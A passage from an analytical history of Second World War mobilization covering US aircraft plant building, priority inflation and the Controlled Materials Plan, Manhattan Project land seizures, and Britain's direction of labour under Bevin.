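Some car makers were reluctant too. In June 1940 Knudsen asked Ford to make Rolls-Royce Merlin engines for both the United States and Britain. Henry Ford refused to produce for the British, so Knudsen turned to Packard, which agreed. Ford accepted a contract for Pratt & Whitney engines that September, and Buick and Studebaker soon made similar agreements. But in 1941 most of the industry was still building cars for a strong civilian market. The government began cutting car makers' quotas in late summer, and Nelson's limitation order ended civilian production in February 1942.

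The order alone did not provide aircraft factories. Ford's engine works at Dearborn and the Dodge engine plant in Chicago were both new buildings. The Dodge plant cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft engine industry had occupied in January 1941. Existing firms could more easily make aircraft sections and components. Hudson, Chrysler and Goodyear agreed to make sections of the B-26 bomber, the Fisher Body division of General Motors made sections of the B-25, and Briggs, a maker of car bodies, produced gun turrets. Much of what people call the conversion of the car industry consisted of moving its engineers and production methods into plants that the government had built for them.

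Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant near Detroit, shows how long this could take. Under the original plan, Ford would make 100 sets of parts a month for the four-engine B-24 bomber, and two other companies would assemble them at Fort Worth and Tulsa. In 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 150 sets and 200 complete aircraft a month.

Ford broke ground at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and had completed its first bomber there by the autumn of 1942. The plant did not reach its peak of more than 400 aircraft a month until 1944, so raising production to that level took at least as long as building the plant and completing the first bomber. Ford had to train workers new to aircraft and adapt tools made for long, unchanging production runs to a design that the Army kept altering. A priority rating could bring machines to the plant sooner but could do little about either problem.

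The assembly plants had similar trouble. The government signed contracts for those at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha in February and March 1941. In December 1942 General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that they were working at 20 per cent of capacity or less, and they would not reach full operation until late 1943. Going from contract to full operation took more than two and a half years, although the United States was at war for most of that time.

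### Plant seizures

The government seized plants or whole industries several dozen times during the war. An exact number means little because one order could cover a single factory or thousands of coal mines. Most seizures followed a strike, or an employer's or union's refusal to accept a ruling from the National War Labor Board, which settled industrial disputes. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959) therefore treats seizure as a way to enforce labour policy, alongside the threat of drafting workers into the Army.

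The government began seizing plants over labour disputes before Pearl Harbor. In June 1941 Roosevelt sent troops to the North American Aviation plant at Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped production of military aircraft. Section 9 did not fit such cases well, because it dealt with firms that refused orders, and this company was willing to fill them. In June 1943, during a series of coal strikes, Congress gave the president explicit authority to seize plants over labour disputes.

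Very few seizures were meant to raise output at badly run factories. In April 1942 the Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster Aeronautical because of poor management and replaced its leadership. In most other seizures, officials left the existing managers in place and tried to restart work. This could prevent a long strike from reducing output, but it could not raise a plant's capacity. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 also arose from a labour dispute.

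### Did Pearl Harbor start the buildout?

The dates of the RFC's authorizations provide a direct test, since they record when the government decided to pay for plants and equipment.

| Period | RFC authorizations ($ million) | Share of wartime total |
|---|---|---|
| June–December 1940 | 321 | 3% |
| January–June 1941 | 468 | 5% |
| July–December 1941 | 1,315 | 13% |
| January–June 1942 | 4,216 | 43% |
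| July–December 1942 | 931 | 10% |
| 1943–1945 | 2,532 | 26% |

The RFC had authorized $2.1 billion by the end of 1941, so the buildout began before Pearl Harbor. The attack increased its scale, and the RFC authorized more in the first three months of 1942 than in the previous year and a half.

On 7 December 1941 none of the new combat aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had delivered a plane, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and none reached full production before 1943. This and the figures above make it difficult to accept the claim in *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, that most of the new munitions plants were operating before the United States entered the war. The claim is wrong for combat aircraft, but it may be right for powder, explosives and ammunition works, many of which the Army financed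 without the RFC. Those works started from very little capacity, since in July 1940 the entire American industry could produce only 12 tons of the explosive TNT a day.

The older aircraft plants sustained production through the first year of war, using extensions funded by foreign and American money in 1940 and 1941. Without that early start, the first contracts for new bomber plants might have followed Pearl Harbor instead of preceding it by nine or ten months. If those plants had then taken as long as Tulsa and Fort Worth did, they would have reached full operation in the second half of 1944. Wartime urgency would have shortened this somewhat, because after Pearl Harbor the Army Air Forces paid the extra cost of 24-hour construction and no company could still doubt that there would be a market for bombers.

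The country soon had more factory space than it could use. Surpluses of machine tools appeared in 1942 and became substantial by the middle of 1943. Aircraft deliveries still ran late, partly because of poor management and shortages of workers and materials. Building more factories could not relieve those shortages and would have used steel and copper that existing factories needed.

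## Rationing steel, copper and aluminium in the United States, 1942–1945

By the summer of 1942 many American war plants had enough floor space but not enough metal. TIME's *Last Chance for Purp* (1942) reported that demand for steel in June was 11.1 million tons, while the available supply was 5.7 million. The engine maker Wright Aeronautical shut a department of 3,000 workers in Paterson, New Jersey, for two days because it lacked materials. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war agencies, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly that summer and autumn because materials did not arrive.

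### Why top ratings stopped working

A priority rating moves a buyer up a supplier's queue only if most other orders there have a lower rating or none. In 1942 military purchasing officers could issue ratings themselves, and each had reason to give his own programme the highest one. A supplier with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them in the order they arrived. The services began using new classes that outranked the old top rating, A-1-a, but some manufacturers soon had more orders in one of these classes, AA-1, than they could fill at once. Ratings lose value as more orders receive the top one, which is called priority inflation.

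Suppose a mill rolls 100 tons of steel plate a month and receives four orders for 50 tons each. Demand is then twice supply, roughly as it was for steel that June. The most urgent order, for escort vessels, arrived third.

| Ratings (invented example) | Cargo ships (1st to order) | Tanks (2nd) | Escort vessels (3rd) | Trucks (4th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order has a rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
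| Only escort vessels have the top rating | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All four have the top rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only escort vessels have a new, higher rating | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All four have the new rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The escort vessels get steel only while the other buyers lack the same priority rating. Once all four buyers have it, the result is the same as if none did. The mill ships 100 tons in every case, so two of the four always go without.

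Shortages also encouraged firms to order too much. If each buyer in the last row expects to receive less than it orders and asks for 100 tons, the cargo shipyard takes the mill's entire output and stores half of it. *Full Tide of War* describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

### The Production Requirements Plan

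Donald Nelson of the War Production Board first tried to replace the queue for materials with a ration for each factory. Under his Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its stocks of materials, its past use and its needs for the coming quarter. The Board added up these reports, divided the expected supply among the factories and authorized each one to buy a set amount.

Officials began testing the system in December 1941, the month before the Board was created, and at first firms took part voluntarily. Some asked, "Do you want arms or reports?" Nelson then made the plan compulsory for the last quarter of 1942. TIME reported that 25,000 contractors had to file, while *Full Tide of War* says the plan covered about 10,000 of the larger ones.

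The reports helped by exposing large excess stocks, but they did not stop firms from exaggerating their needs. Firms had to forecast about five months ahead, and one that had asked for too much could always say that an expected contract had fallen through. The Board was also rationing metal for programmes it did not control, because the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships, could still sign contracts and give them high ratings.

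General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service, and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the head of the Army and Navy Munitions Board, preferred a system of warrants, in which each war contract would come with the right to buy specific amounts of metal at specific times. TIME objected that neither scheme would settle which weapons mattered most. The schemes also could not have worked while total military orders far exceeded what the country could make.

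### The feasibility dispute

Nelson had given the question of the total to a Planning Committee led by the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, ran its research section. They converted the military programme into dollars, raw materials and workers, then compared it with what the whole economy could produce.

The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first results, from February 1942. The country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943. Schedules for 1942 already stood at $47 billion, up from $35 billion two months earlier. Nelson still decided to aim for the higher total.

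By autumn the gap was much wider. On 6 October Nathan told the Board that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, which *Full Tide of War* puts at some $45 billion too much. He wanted the services to accept less, and the economists argued that impossible targets also led to the wrong mix of goods, because factories got ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones that were needed with them. Steel, for example, went into products that would sit in storage for two years, while articles needed for the landings in North Africa were held up for lack of it.

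Officers defended high targets as a spur to production and wanted deeper cuts in civilian goods. According to HistoryNet, the two sides argued for two weeks before the military accepted that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production". Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise their programme. The Army had already cut its 1942 plan from $45 billion in April to $40 billion in September. In November it cut the plan again to $31 billion, about what the country actually produced under it. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, counts the decision that followed the dispute among those that fixed the size of the American forces.

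The economists were right that $115 billion could not be achieved. The War Production Board later valued munitions, war construction and new war plants in 1943 at $79.8 billion. However, the economists' early estimates were too low. Output in 1942 exceeded their limit by about 10 per cent, and output in 1943 probably exceeded their February estimate by more than that, although differences in prices and coverage prevent an exact comparison.

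### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In September 1942 Eberstadt moved to the War Production Board as the vice chairman responsible for materials. He put the supporters of several rival schemes in a locked room with British advisers who had flown over to help. The Board announced the resulting compromise, the Controlled Materials Plan, on 2 November.

It rationed steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that control of three metals would be enough to steer most of the industrial economy. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) defined the controlled materials as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in listed forms and shapes. Each quarter, officials and firms went through the same steps:

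1. Government bodies that ran war or essential civilian programmes, known as claimant agencies, calculated how much of each metal their programmes needed. They used bills of materials, which listed the metal in each product. There were 14 claimant agencies by August 1943, including the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission.
2. The Board's Requirements Committee compared these claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a lump sum of each metal.
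3. Each agency adjusted its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors, the firms that held contracts directly with it.
4. Each prime contractor passed part of its allotment to its suppliers, who did the same with theirs, all the way down the chain.

In the invented example, officials would hand out rights to about 100 tons of plate instead of letting buyers order 200. They might give the Navy 50 tons for escort vessels and the Army 50 tons. The Army would then have to choose between tanks and trucks, a choice that under the ratings had in effect depended on the mill's order book.

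The chain of allotments was too long for some goods, such as repair supplies for mines and mills, so the Board handled those itself. Priority ratings also stayed in use to settle conflicts over delivery dates, according to an August 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Defense Department still uses priority ratings.

The Plan did not ration finished parts. There might be enough steel for every ship due in a quarter but too few valves or motors. The Board handled these shortages separately, under another vice chairman, Charles Wilson of General Electric. From February 1943 it could approve delivery schedules for the scarcest parts and forbid changes to those schedules.

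The Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943, 150 days after it was announced, and full effect on 1 July, 241 days after the announcement. The government had been able to allocate materials under the amended priority statute since 31 May 1941, so it took 25 months to get a full system running. By 1 July 1943 the country had been at war for 571 days, almost as long as it had spent in the First World War. The government needed less preparation when it revived the Plan in 1951.

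### Did the Plan raise output?

*Full Tide of War* calls Eberstadt's reforms "epochal" and says the wartime controls as a whole were extraordinarily successful. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) attributes that year's output partly to allocations, priorities and scheduling, though the Board was reporting on its own work. Eliot Janeway made the boldest claim, writing in a 1951 history of mobilization that the Plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower".

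*The Paradox of Planning*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that the Plan came too late to have done so. The paper traces Janeway's claim to annual figures, which do rise steeply between 1942 and 1943, the year the Plan began.

| Annual war output ($ billion, 1943 prices) | 1942 | 1943 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Production Board, munitions | 31.6 | 56.4 | 78% |
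| Kuznets, war output adjusted for inefficiency in new industries | 28.7 | 48.2 | 68% |
| Kendrick, national security spending | 51.7 | 80.4 | 56% |

Output figures are evidence against Janeway's account. Munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak in July 1943, according to the War Production Board's monthly index. By Kuznets's quarterly estimates, net war output rose only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

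The paper also uses statistical tests to find the months in which the growth of output changed pace. Growth in total munitions output rose from 0.65 to 4.35 index points a month in January 1942, and output began to decline in December 1943. The tests found no change in the pace of total output around April or July 1943. Ammunition was the only category to accelerate between January 1942 and December 1943, and it did so in February 1943, before the Plan took effect.

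Another of the paper's tests could easily miss a large effect in either direction. It is a regression that allows for the number of unemployed workers, and it finds munitions output growing 1.16 percentage points a month faster under the Plan. That difference is not statistically significant, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 2.8 points. The monthly level of output is better evidence because it limits how much the Plan could have added. Most categories peaked by the end of 1943, about half a year after the Plan took full effect. Even if the Plan had doubled the growth rate in that time, it would have brought the peak forward by only about half a year, and for only the last seventh of output.

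The supply of metal also improved before the Plan could have had much effect. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October. Both then fell because buyers cut their orders, although the mills could have produced more. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies gave prime contractors rights to only 88 per cent of the available aluminium, which suggests that the agencies were not desperate for metal.

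The case is less clear for carbon steel, the metal probably in shortest supply. Agencies asked for 19.6 million tons in that quarter, when the supply was 15.4 million. Even after the Board cut the agencies' claims, prime contractors received rights to about 3 per cent more steel than the mills were expected to make. Steel production did not peak until March 1944. If the Plan helped anywhere, it was probably by keeping steel from projects that could wait. But output per hour of labour in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose only about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. *The Paradox of Planning* treats this rise as the most the Plan could have contributed there, and argues that the true figure was much lower because yards were becoming more efficient through long runs of identical ships.

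The aircraft industry is a poor example of the Plan's success, because the Board did not fully enforce the Plan there for two quarters. The office that allocated aluminium for aircraft overstated its needs, received less than it requested, and did not cut its production plans to match. Its stated needs did not match production until about two months before aircraft output peaked in March 1944.

### Build time, profits and earlier controls

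*The Paradox of Planning* offers two other explanations for the rise. The first is that factories take time to build and workers take time to learn. The dates fit this well. Federal authorizations for new plants peaked in the first half of 1942, and plants begun then would have reached high output in 1943 under almost any system of rationing. Learning also began well before the Plan. Output per munitions worker nearly tripled in the year to September 1942, then rose by about a quarter the following year.

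The paper's second explanation is that firms and workers responded to money, much as people had in the California gold rush. Corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, in 1939 prices. The aluminium producer Alcoa had been criticised for expanding too slowly, but it built new plants once the Defense Plant Corporation offered good profits at little risk. Its output tripled between 1941 and 1943.

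The gold rush comparison explains why firms wanted war work better than it explains how scarce metal reached the right factories. In 1942 the government was the main buyer of arms, paid for most of the new plants and had freed steel by halting civilian car production. The government had therefore largely created, partly by compulsion, the market that coordinated production.

A defender of the Plan could still argue that firms changed their behaviour as soon as the Board announced it in November 1942. *The Paradox of Planning* argues that few businessmen took the announcement seriously, and that a firm expecting strict rationing in eight months would have had reason to hoard. The Plan may also have prevented a collapse in late 1943. The paper argues that this is doubtful, since a plant with trained workers and secure supplies can usually maintain its output as long as orders continue. That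 argument is fairly convincing for copper and aluminium but less so for steel, given that production lines had stopped for lack of materials only a year earlier.

*The Paradox of Planning* tests only the Controlled Materials Plan, so it does not show what output would have been in 1942 and early 1943 without the limitation orders, the Production Requirements Plan or the cuts that followed the feasibility dispute. Those cuts probably mattered more than the Controlled Materials Plan, because no method of sharing out metal could have supplied a $115 billion programme. They also took effect sooner. *Full Tide of War* reports that Nelson moved several of Eberstadt's divisions to Wilson in February 1943 partly because he recognized that control of materials had become less urgent. Nelson dismissed Eberstadt less than two weeks later, before the Controlled Materials Plan had come into force.

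The production index adds up weapons at fixed prices, so it cannot show whether the services got the right mix of equipment at the right time, which was one of the Plan's main aims. Records of planned and actual deliveries of urgent items, such as escort vessels and landing craft, would be a better test.

The Plan remained in force until the end of the war, but the shortages behind it had mostly ended by 1944. The War Production Board reported that materials and factory space were largely sufficient that year and sometimes at risk of surplus. Only labour still seemed really scarce, with shortages in particular skills, plants and towns that shifted too quickly for long-range planning.

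## Taking land for the Manhattan Project, 1942–1944

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, competed with every other war programme for the same metals. It also needed three large, isolated sites, all of which were already inhabited. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would enrich uranium, and a pilot reactor there would make small amounts of plutonium. Much bigger reactors at Hanford, Washington, would make plutonium in quantity. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, would design the bomb. The Army gained the right to occupy Oak Ridge and Hanford within about two weeks of formally deciding to acquire them, then argued with the owners for years over payment.

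### Title first, price later

A dispute over price can delay condemnation for a long time if the government must wait for the verdict before it gets the land. In *United States v. Certain Lands, Etc* (1941), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York explained that New York's law worked this way. Congress had removed this wait for federal projects in *An Act To expedite the construction of public buildings and works* (1931).

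The Act let a federal agency file a declaration of taking at any time before the final judgment. According to the U.S. Code (2000), the declaration had to:

- cite the legal authority for the taking and the public use;
- describe the land and include a plan of it;
- specify the interest taken, which could be full ownership or something less;
- give the agency's own estimate of just compensation.

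Once the agency had filed the declaration and deposited the estimated sum with the court, the United States owned the land. The court could then set a date for the occupants to leave. Owners could draw on the deposit and still go to trial for more. If they won, the government owed them the difference, with interest at 6 per cent a year.

Staff had to map, describe and appraise every tract covered by a declaration of taking. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the Army take possession before this work was done. The Army filed one petition for a whole site, obtained a court order for possession, and then filed declarations for groups of tracts.

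According to the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, the court gave the Army possession of 56,200 acres at Oak Ridge from 7 October 1942. The project office told the first group of owners to leave by 15 November. The Army filed its first declarations of taking on 18 November, so these owners had to leave before the government owned their land or had deposited any money for it.

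| Step (days after the formal decision to acquire) | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to acquire | 29 Sept 1942 (0) | 8 Feb 1943 (0) | 25 Nov 1942 (0) |
| Right to possession | 7 Oct 1942 (8) | 23 Feb 1943 (15) | 8 Apr 1943 (134), federal forest only |
| First occupants due out | 15 Nov 1942 (47) | 28 Apr 1943 (79) | 8 Feb 1943 (75) |
| First declaration of taking | 18 Nov 1942 (50) | 20 May 1943 (101) | – |
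| Main construction begins | 2 Feb 1943 (126), pilot reactor | second half of 1943, first reactor | by 8 Feb 1943 (75) |
| First jury trial on price | 18 May 1943 (231) | 7 Oct 1943 (241) | – |
| First operation | 4 Nov 1943 (401), pilot reactor | 26 Sept 1944 (596), first reactor | April 1943 (about 140), laboratory |

### Oak Ridge

The Army tentatively chose Tennessee in June 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site*, and asked for an appraisal of the land in July. It did not commit until 19 September, when the project's new head, General Leslie Groves, approved the purchase. The decision took nearly three months, while the legal steps from directive to possession took eight days.

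About 3,000 people lived on the site, according to the National Park Service's *About Oak Ridge*. The Tennessee Encyclopedia describes how some learned from notices nailed to their fence posts that they had to leave. The Army cleared the land in stages between November and the middle of February, and many families had only a few weeks to move. It let some people without money stay longer and never asked the court for an eviction order.

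Some of these families had already lost one farm to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams. Nearby farms were scarce and expensive, and rationing of tires and gasoline made moving harder. Owners with sound title could usually withdraw 75 per cent of the deposit for their land, but the law did not compensate them for moving costs.

Local newspapers published the amounts the Army had deposited for the land, and owners began to organise. Under Tennessee law, a panel called a Jury of View first inspected the land and proposed a price, which either side could appeal. The Army deposited $8,572 for one farm, the panel awarded $12,250, and a court jury awarded $16,000. The Army stopped using the panels after five cases.

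A House subcommittee held two days of hearings near the site in August 1943, at the request of Tennessee congressman John Jennings. Owners said that the Army had appraised their land at half its true value and that negotiators had misled them about when they would be paid. The subcommittee made ten recommendations, including that the War Department review payments to people who had been persuaded to accept too little, use appraisers who knew the area, and account for relocation costs.

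The Manhattan District rejected most of the criticism. It argued that paying for relocation would require a new law and that there were too few qualified local appraisers for such a large job. It admitted one case of misrepresentation, dismissed the negotiator, and returned the owner's signed agreement. A jury later awarded that owner about $2,000 more than the Army had deposited.

The Army bought 806 tracts outright for about $2.6 million. Owners of 506 settled at or below the appraised value, and owners of 151 settled above it. Juries set the price of the other 149, awarding 41 per cent more than the original appraisals. That figure probably exaggerates how far the Army undervalued the land overall, since owners with the strongest complaints were more likely to go to trial. But the 506 settlements don't show that the appraisals were fair, because many of those owners had already lost their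 land and needed money to move.

### Hanford

The Hanford site covered about 428,000 acres. The Army bought 127,000 acres at its centre and around the town of Richland, leased 189,000, and restricted the use of another 41,000. The government already owned the rest. About 1,500 people lived on the site, and nearly 2,000 owners held land there.

The Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition* explains that the Army and its contractor, du Pont, did not expect large-scale construction before the summer of 1943. The Army therefore held back its declarations of taking and tried to buy land by agreement. It also wanted farmers to harvest their crops, because the country feared food shortages.

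This delay was meant to reduce opposition, but it made settlement harder. Crops grew well and prices rose, so owners expected more for their land. They could also organise and get lawyers through their existing irrigation districts. On 5 July 1943 the Army ordered the remaining residents of the land it was buying to leave within two days. It then brought in federal prisoners to harvest the crops, which angered the former owners further.

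The dispute also put the choice of site at risk. At a cabinet meeting on 17 June, President Roosevelt asked whether the project might move its plutonium plant elsewhere. Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that Hanford was the only place "where the work could be done so well", and Stimson reassured the president.

Jury trials began in October 1943. According to the Manhattan District's volume on Hanford, some juries awarded more than the highest value that the owners' own witnesses had given. This gave other owners good reason to wait, and settlements fell from about 108 a month before the first trial to fewer than 7 a month afterwards. They recovered to about 75 a month after April 1944, when the government agreed to pay up to 20 per cent more than its highest appraisal for farmland. At the end of 1946, 237 cases were still open. The total cost was about $5.1 million. The disputes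 did not stop du Pont from building, because the Army already had possession of the land.

The Wanapum, a Native American people who fished and wintered along this part of the Columbia River, also lost access to the land. They held no deeds, and the government compensated people with recorded property interests.

### Los Alamos

Most of the Los Alamos site was already public land. An Army memo of 25 November 1942 proposed taking about 54,000 acres, of which only 8,900 were private, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's early years. About two dozen homesteaders owned some of the private land, and the rest was in two larger properties, the Anchor Ranch and the Los Alamos Ranch School, a boys' boarding school.

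The school received notice on 7 December and had until 8 February to close. Judson, in *Background To 'Oppenheimer' Movie Chapter 4*, writes that it cancelled the Christmas holidays so that the boys could finish their courses. Builders started digging before the boys had left, because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, feared that waiting would delay the bomb's design. Stimson did not formally request the Forest Service's land until 22 March 1943, and received it on 8 April. Work evidently went ahead without the paperwork, since both parties belonged to the same government.

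The school received around $335,000. Many of the homesteaders were Hispanic, and the National Park Service's *Hispanic Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that the government later acknowledged paying them less than others for their property. They also had no lawyers. Congress created a $10 million compensation fund in 2004, more than 60 years after they lost their land.

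### The top priority rating

In the summer of 1942 the project's orders were rated AA-3, behind the AA-1 orders that were already overloading some manufacturers. Because copper was scarce, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead of copper in the magnet windings of a uranium plant.

According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013), Groves learned on 17 September that he would run the project and secured authority to use the AAA rating before turning to the Oak Ridge site. Groves recalled in his memoirs that Donald Nelson of the War Production Board at first refused. Nelson gave way when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project should be abandoned because the Board would not cooperate.

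Priority inflation did not weaken the AAA rating because few buyers had it and the project used it only for orders that would have arrived late under a lower rating. It is hard to say how many weeks this saved, since the project's finances and political support improved in the same months.

### How much time condemnation saved

The dates of the first jury trials give a rough estimate of the delay if the Army had been forced to wait for verdicts before taking land. At the pilot reactor's site in Oak Ridge, it could not have had a disputed tract before 18 May 1943, about three and a half months after builders broke ground. At Hanford, the first trial began three months after the Army removed the last owners from the land it was buying.

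The actual time saved could be longer, because hundreds of cases followed these first trials. But if construction had depended on the most important tracts, the government would have sought earlier trials for them, which would make the saving smaller. The time saved was probably several months at each site, and possibly a year.

Higher offers might have achieved some of this without compulsion. All the land at Hanford cost little compared with the plant built on it, and settlements recovered once the Army offered more. But money could not have solved every problem quickly. Many titles at Oak Ridge were defective, so even willing owners could not always sell. At Hanford, even at 108 settlements a month, the Army would have needed about 19 months to buy all 2,008 tracts it wanted to own outright, until roughly the time the first reactor started. Construction could have begun on the land already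 bought, but a single owner who refused to sell could have blocked a reactor site or its safety zone.

Obtaining possession of the land took only 15 of the 596 days between Hanford's directive and the start of its first reactor. Design, construction and equipment took up most of the rest. The reactor shut down within about a day of starting because xenon, a gas produced by fission, was absorbing the neutrons that sustained the reaction. Operators had to load more fuel, and the reactor did not reach full power until February 1945, a four-month delay that faster land acquisition could not have shortened.

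Secrecy probably helped by preventing public debate about the dangers of the plants. The Army described Oak Ridge and Los Alamos as demolition ranges. But secrecy also made the land harder to acquire. At Hanford, people saw du Pont's name on workers' badges and suspected that the government was taking farms for a private company. The Manhattan District later conceded that simply saying the land was for a war plant might have prevented some of the local hostility, which it believed had spread to jurors.

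No law required the Army to study the plants' environmental effects before building them, though one would today. At Hanford, the Army could have done such a study in the 147 days between the directive and the removal of the last owners without delaying construction much. A longer study would probably have delayed the reactors unless the Army had started it before choosing the site. The Army had less time at Oak Ridge, where only 47 days passed between the directive and the first deadline for residents to leave.

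## Directing workers in Britain and the United States, 1940–1945

In May 1940 the British government took the power to order almost any civilian into a job. The US government never had that power, though its officials found many other ways to steer workers towards war plants. Comparing the two countries helps show how much time compulsion saved, but only roughly, because Britain was much closer to running out of workers.

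### Why Bevin waited

On 22 May 1940, as German armies overran northern France, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in about three hours. The Act let ministers make regulations controlling people and property, and they made Regulation 58A the same day. It allowed the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, to issue orders, which officials called directions, requiring any person in the country to do any work that person was capable of doing.

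Bevin, a former trade union leader, had left compulsion out of his plan for labour. According to *Manpower*, an official history (Parker, 1957), the former prime minister Neville Chamberlain proposed it, and the War Cabinet preferred Chamberlain's version. Bevin made little use of compulsion at first. His officials issued 2,943 directions up to the end of July 1941, compared with 221,011 in the second half of 1942.

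| British measure | Date | Days after Regulation 58A |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 58A | 22 May 1940 | 0 |
| Order 1305, banning most strikes | 25 July 1940 | 64 |
| War Cabinet approves tighter labour controls | 20 January 1941 | 243 |
| First Essential Work Order | 5 March 1941 | 287 |
| First registration of civilians for war work | 5 April 1941 | 318 |
| Conscription of women | December 1941 | about 575 |
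| Directions begin on a large scale | second half of 1942 | 770 or more |
| Ballot for the coal mines | January 1944 | about 1,320 |

Most of this delay was deliberate. Bevin was reluctant to order people to work for private employers. He also thought that workers sent to a distant town would produce little unless they had fair pay, lodgings and decent food. In 1940 he could still draw on the unemployed, who numbered about 645,000 in June. Officials interviewed 151,700 of them that summer and judged 77 per cent fit for immediate work, although fewer than half were willing to move to another area.

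By December that reserve was nearly gone. A committee under the economist William Beveridge calculated that munitions plants would need another 580,000 men and 890,000 women by the end of 1941, while the armed forces took 1.75 million more men. The War Cabinet approved tighter controls in January, and the first order followed 44 days later, so the government evidently could have acted much sooner if Bevin had wanted it to.

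Officials also had to learn how to divide workers among competing users. In the summer of 1940 aircraft and ammunition firms had priority for labour, but the priority list kept growing and became less useful, as American priority ratings for metals did in 1942. In early 1941 Prime Minister Winston Churchill limited the Army to about two million men to make its planners economise. From 1942 each ministry that bought weapons also had to plan its output within a total allocation of workers.

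### The Essential Work Orders

The order of March 1941 applied to firms that the Ministry of Labour placed on a register. Before fully registering a firm, the Ministry had to satisfy itself that pay met recognised standards and that welfare arrangements for the workers were suitable. It could register a firm provisionally while it checked.

To leave a registered firm, a worker needed permission from a National Service officer, a Ministry official. The employer needed the officer's permission to dismiss a worker, except for serious misconduct. Either side could appeal within a fortnight to a Local Appeal Board, which had an employers' representative, a workers' representative and a chairman appointed by the Minister. The board made a recommendation, and the officer could then change the decision.

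In return for losing the freedom to quit, workers received a guaranteed wage if they were available and willing to do other reasonable work when their usual job stopped. The guarantee applied by the day to pieceworkers and by the week to people paid by time. If bombs closed a factory, the employer normally had to keep paying workers for a week before dismissing them. According to Hansard (1942), the parliamentary record, one MP complained that the guarantee in the coal mines had cost £645,000 and caused the loss of 250,000 to 300,000 shifts. Without the guarantee, many of those shifts would presumably still have been lost, and the miners would have borne the cost.

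Bevin told Parliament in January 1942 that he knew of no earlier legal right of appeal against dismissal in industry (Hansard, 1942). At first, workers who won an appeal received no back pay, but Bevin soon amended the order to provide it. Other gaps remained. One MP pointed out that government-owned factories did not have to take back workers who won (Hansard, 1942). Another said in May 1943 that the High Court had allowed employers to pay reinstated workers while refusing to let them work (Hansard, 1943).

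Separate orders covered industries with unusual conditions, including coal, shipbuilding and the docks. Dockers had traditionally gone unpaid when no ship needed them. Under the new scheme they had to report for work eleven times a week and move to another port if required, but they received attendance pay when there was no work. Bevin had campaigned for steadier dock employment before the war.

By December 1941 the orders covered about 30,000 workplaces and, by Parker's estimate, 5 million workers, or roughly three in ten people in civilian employment. Officials could refuse moves that would harm war production, but they granted 1.74 million applications to leave, transfer or dismiss during 1942, and 8.9 million in total by the end of 1945.

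Controlling attendance was harder. At first, absent workers committed an offence only if they had disobeyed an officer's direction about attendance. The Ministry of Labour Gazette reported in 1942 that a new order would simplify this procedure and speed up prosecutions.

### Registration, women and the Bevin Boys

From April 1941, women and men above call-up age had to register by age group and describe their current work. Officials then interviewed those who might be more useful elsewhere. They could direct people who had not registered, as Bevin confirmed in Parliament (Hansard), but the registers helped them find likely candidates.

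About 1.27 million older men registered in 1941, but by March 1942 officials had found only about 20,000 they could move. Most of the rest already had important jobs. Women were a much larger reserve of labour. From 16 February 1942, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette, most women aged 20 to 30 could take a new job only through a Ministry office or an approved agency.

By then Parliament had also made women liable for conscription. The law of December 1941 exempted married women, and the government said it would call up only those aged 20 to 30. A conscript could choose between the women's military services, civil defence and certain industrial jobs. Parker thinks the public would have accepted conscripting women some months earlier, and that the hiring restriction could have come about a year earlier.

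Coal mining was harder to staff because the work was dangerous and unpopular. From January 1944 the government used a ballot to send some young men, known as Bevin Boys, to the mines when they became liable for military service. The scheme exempted men in some highly skilled trades and those accepted for flying duties, but not shipyard apprentices who had finished their training. Nearly 12,000 apprentices on the Tyne, on the Clyde and in Huddersfield went on strike against it that spring, while Britain was preparing to invade France.

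### Order 1305 and strikes

Order 1305 of July 1940 banned strikes and lockouts unless someone had reported the dispute to the Minister and he had failed to refer it for settlement within 21 days. A National Arbitration Tribunal could impose binding terms. Unions and employers reported roughly 2,200 disputes during the war, and about half ended without arbitration.

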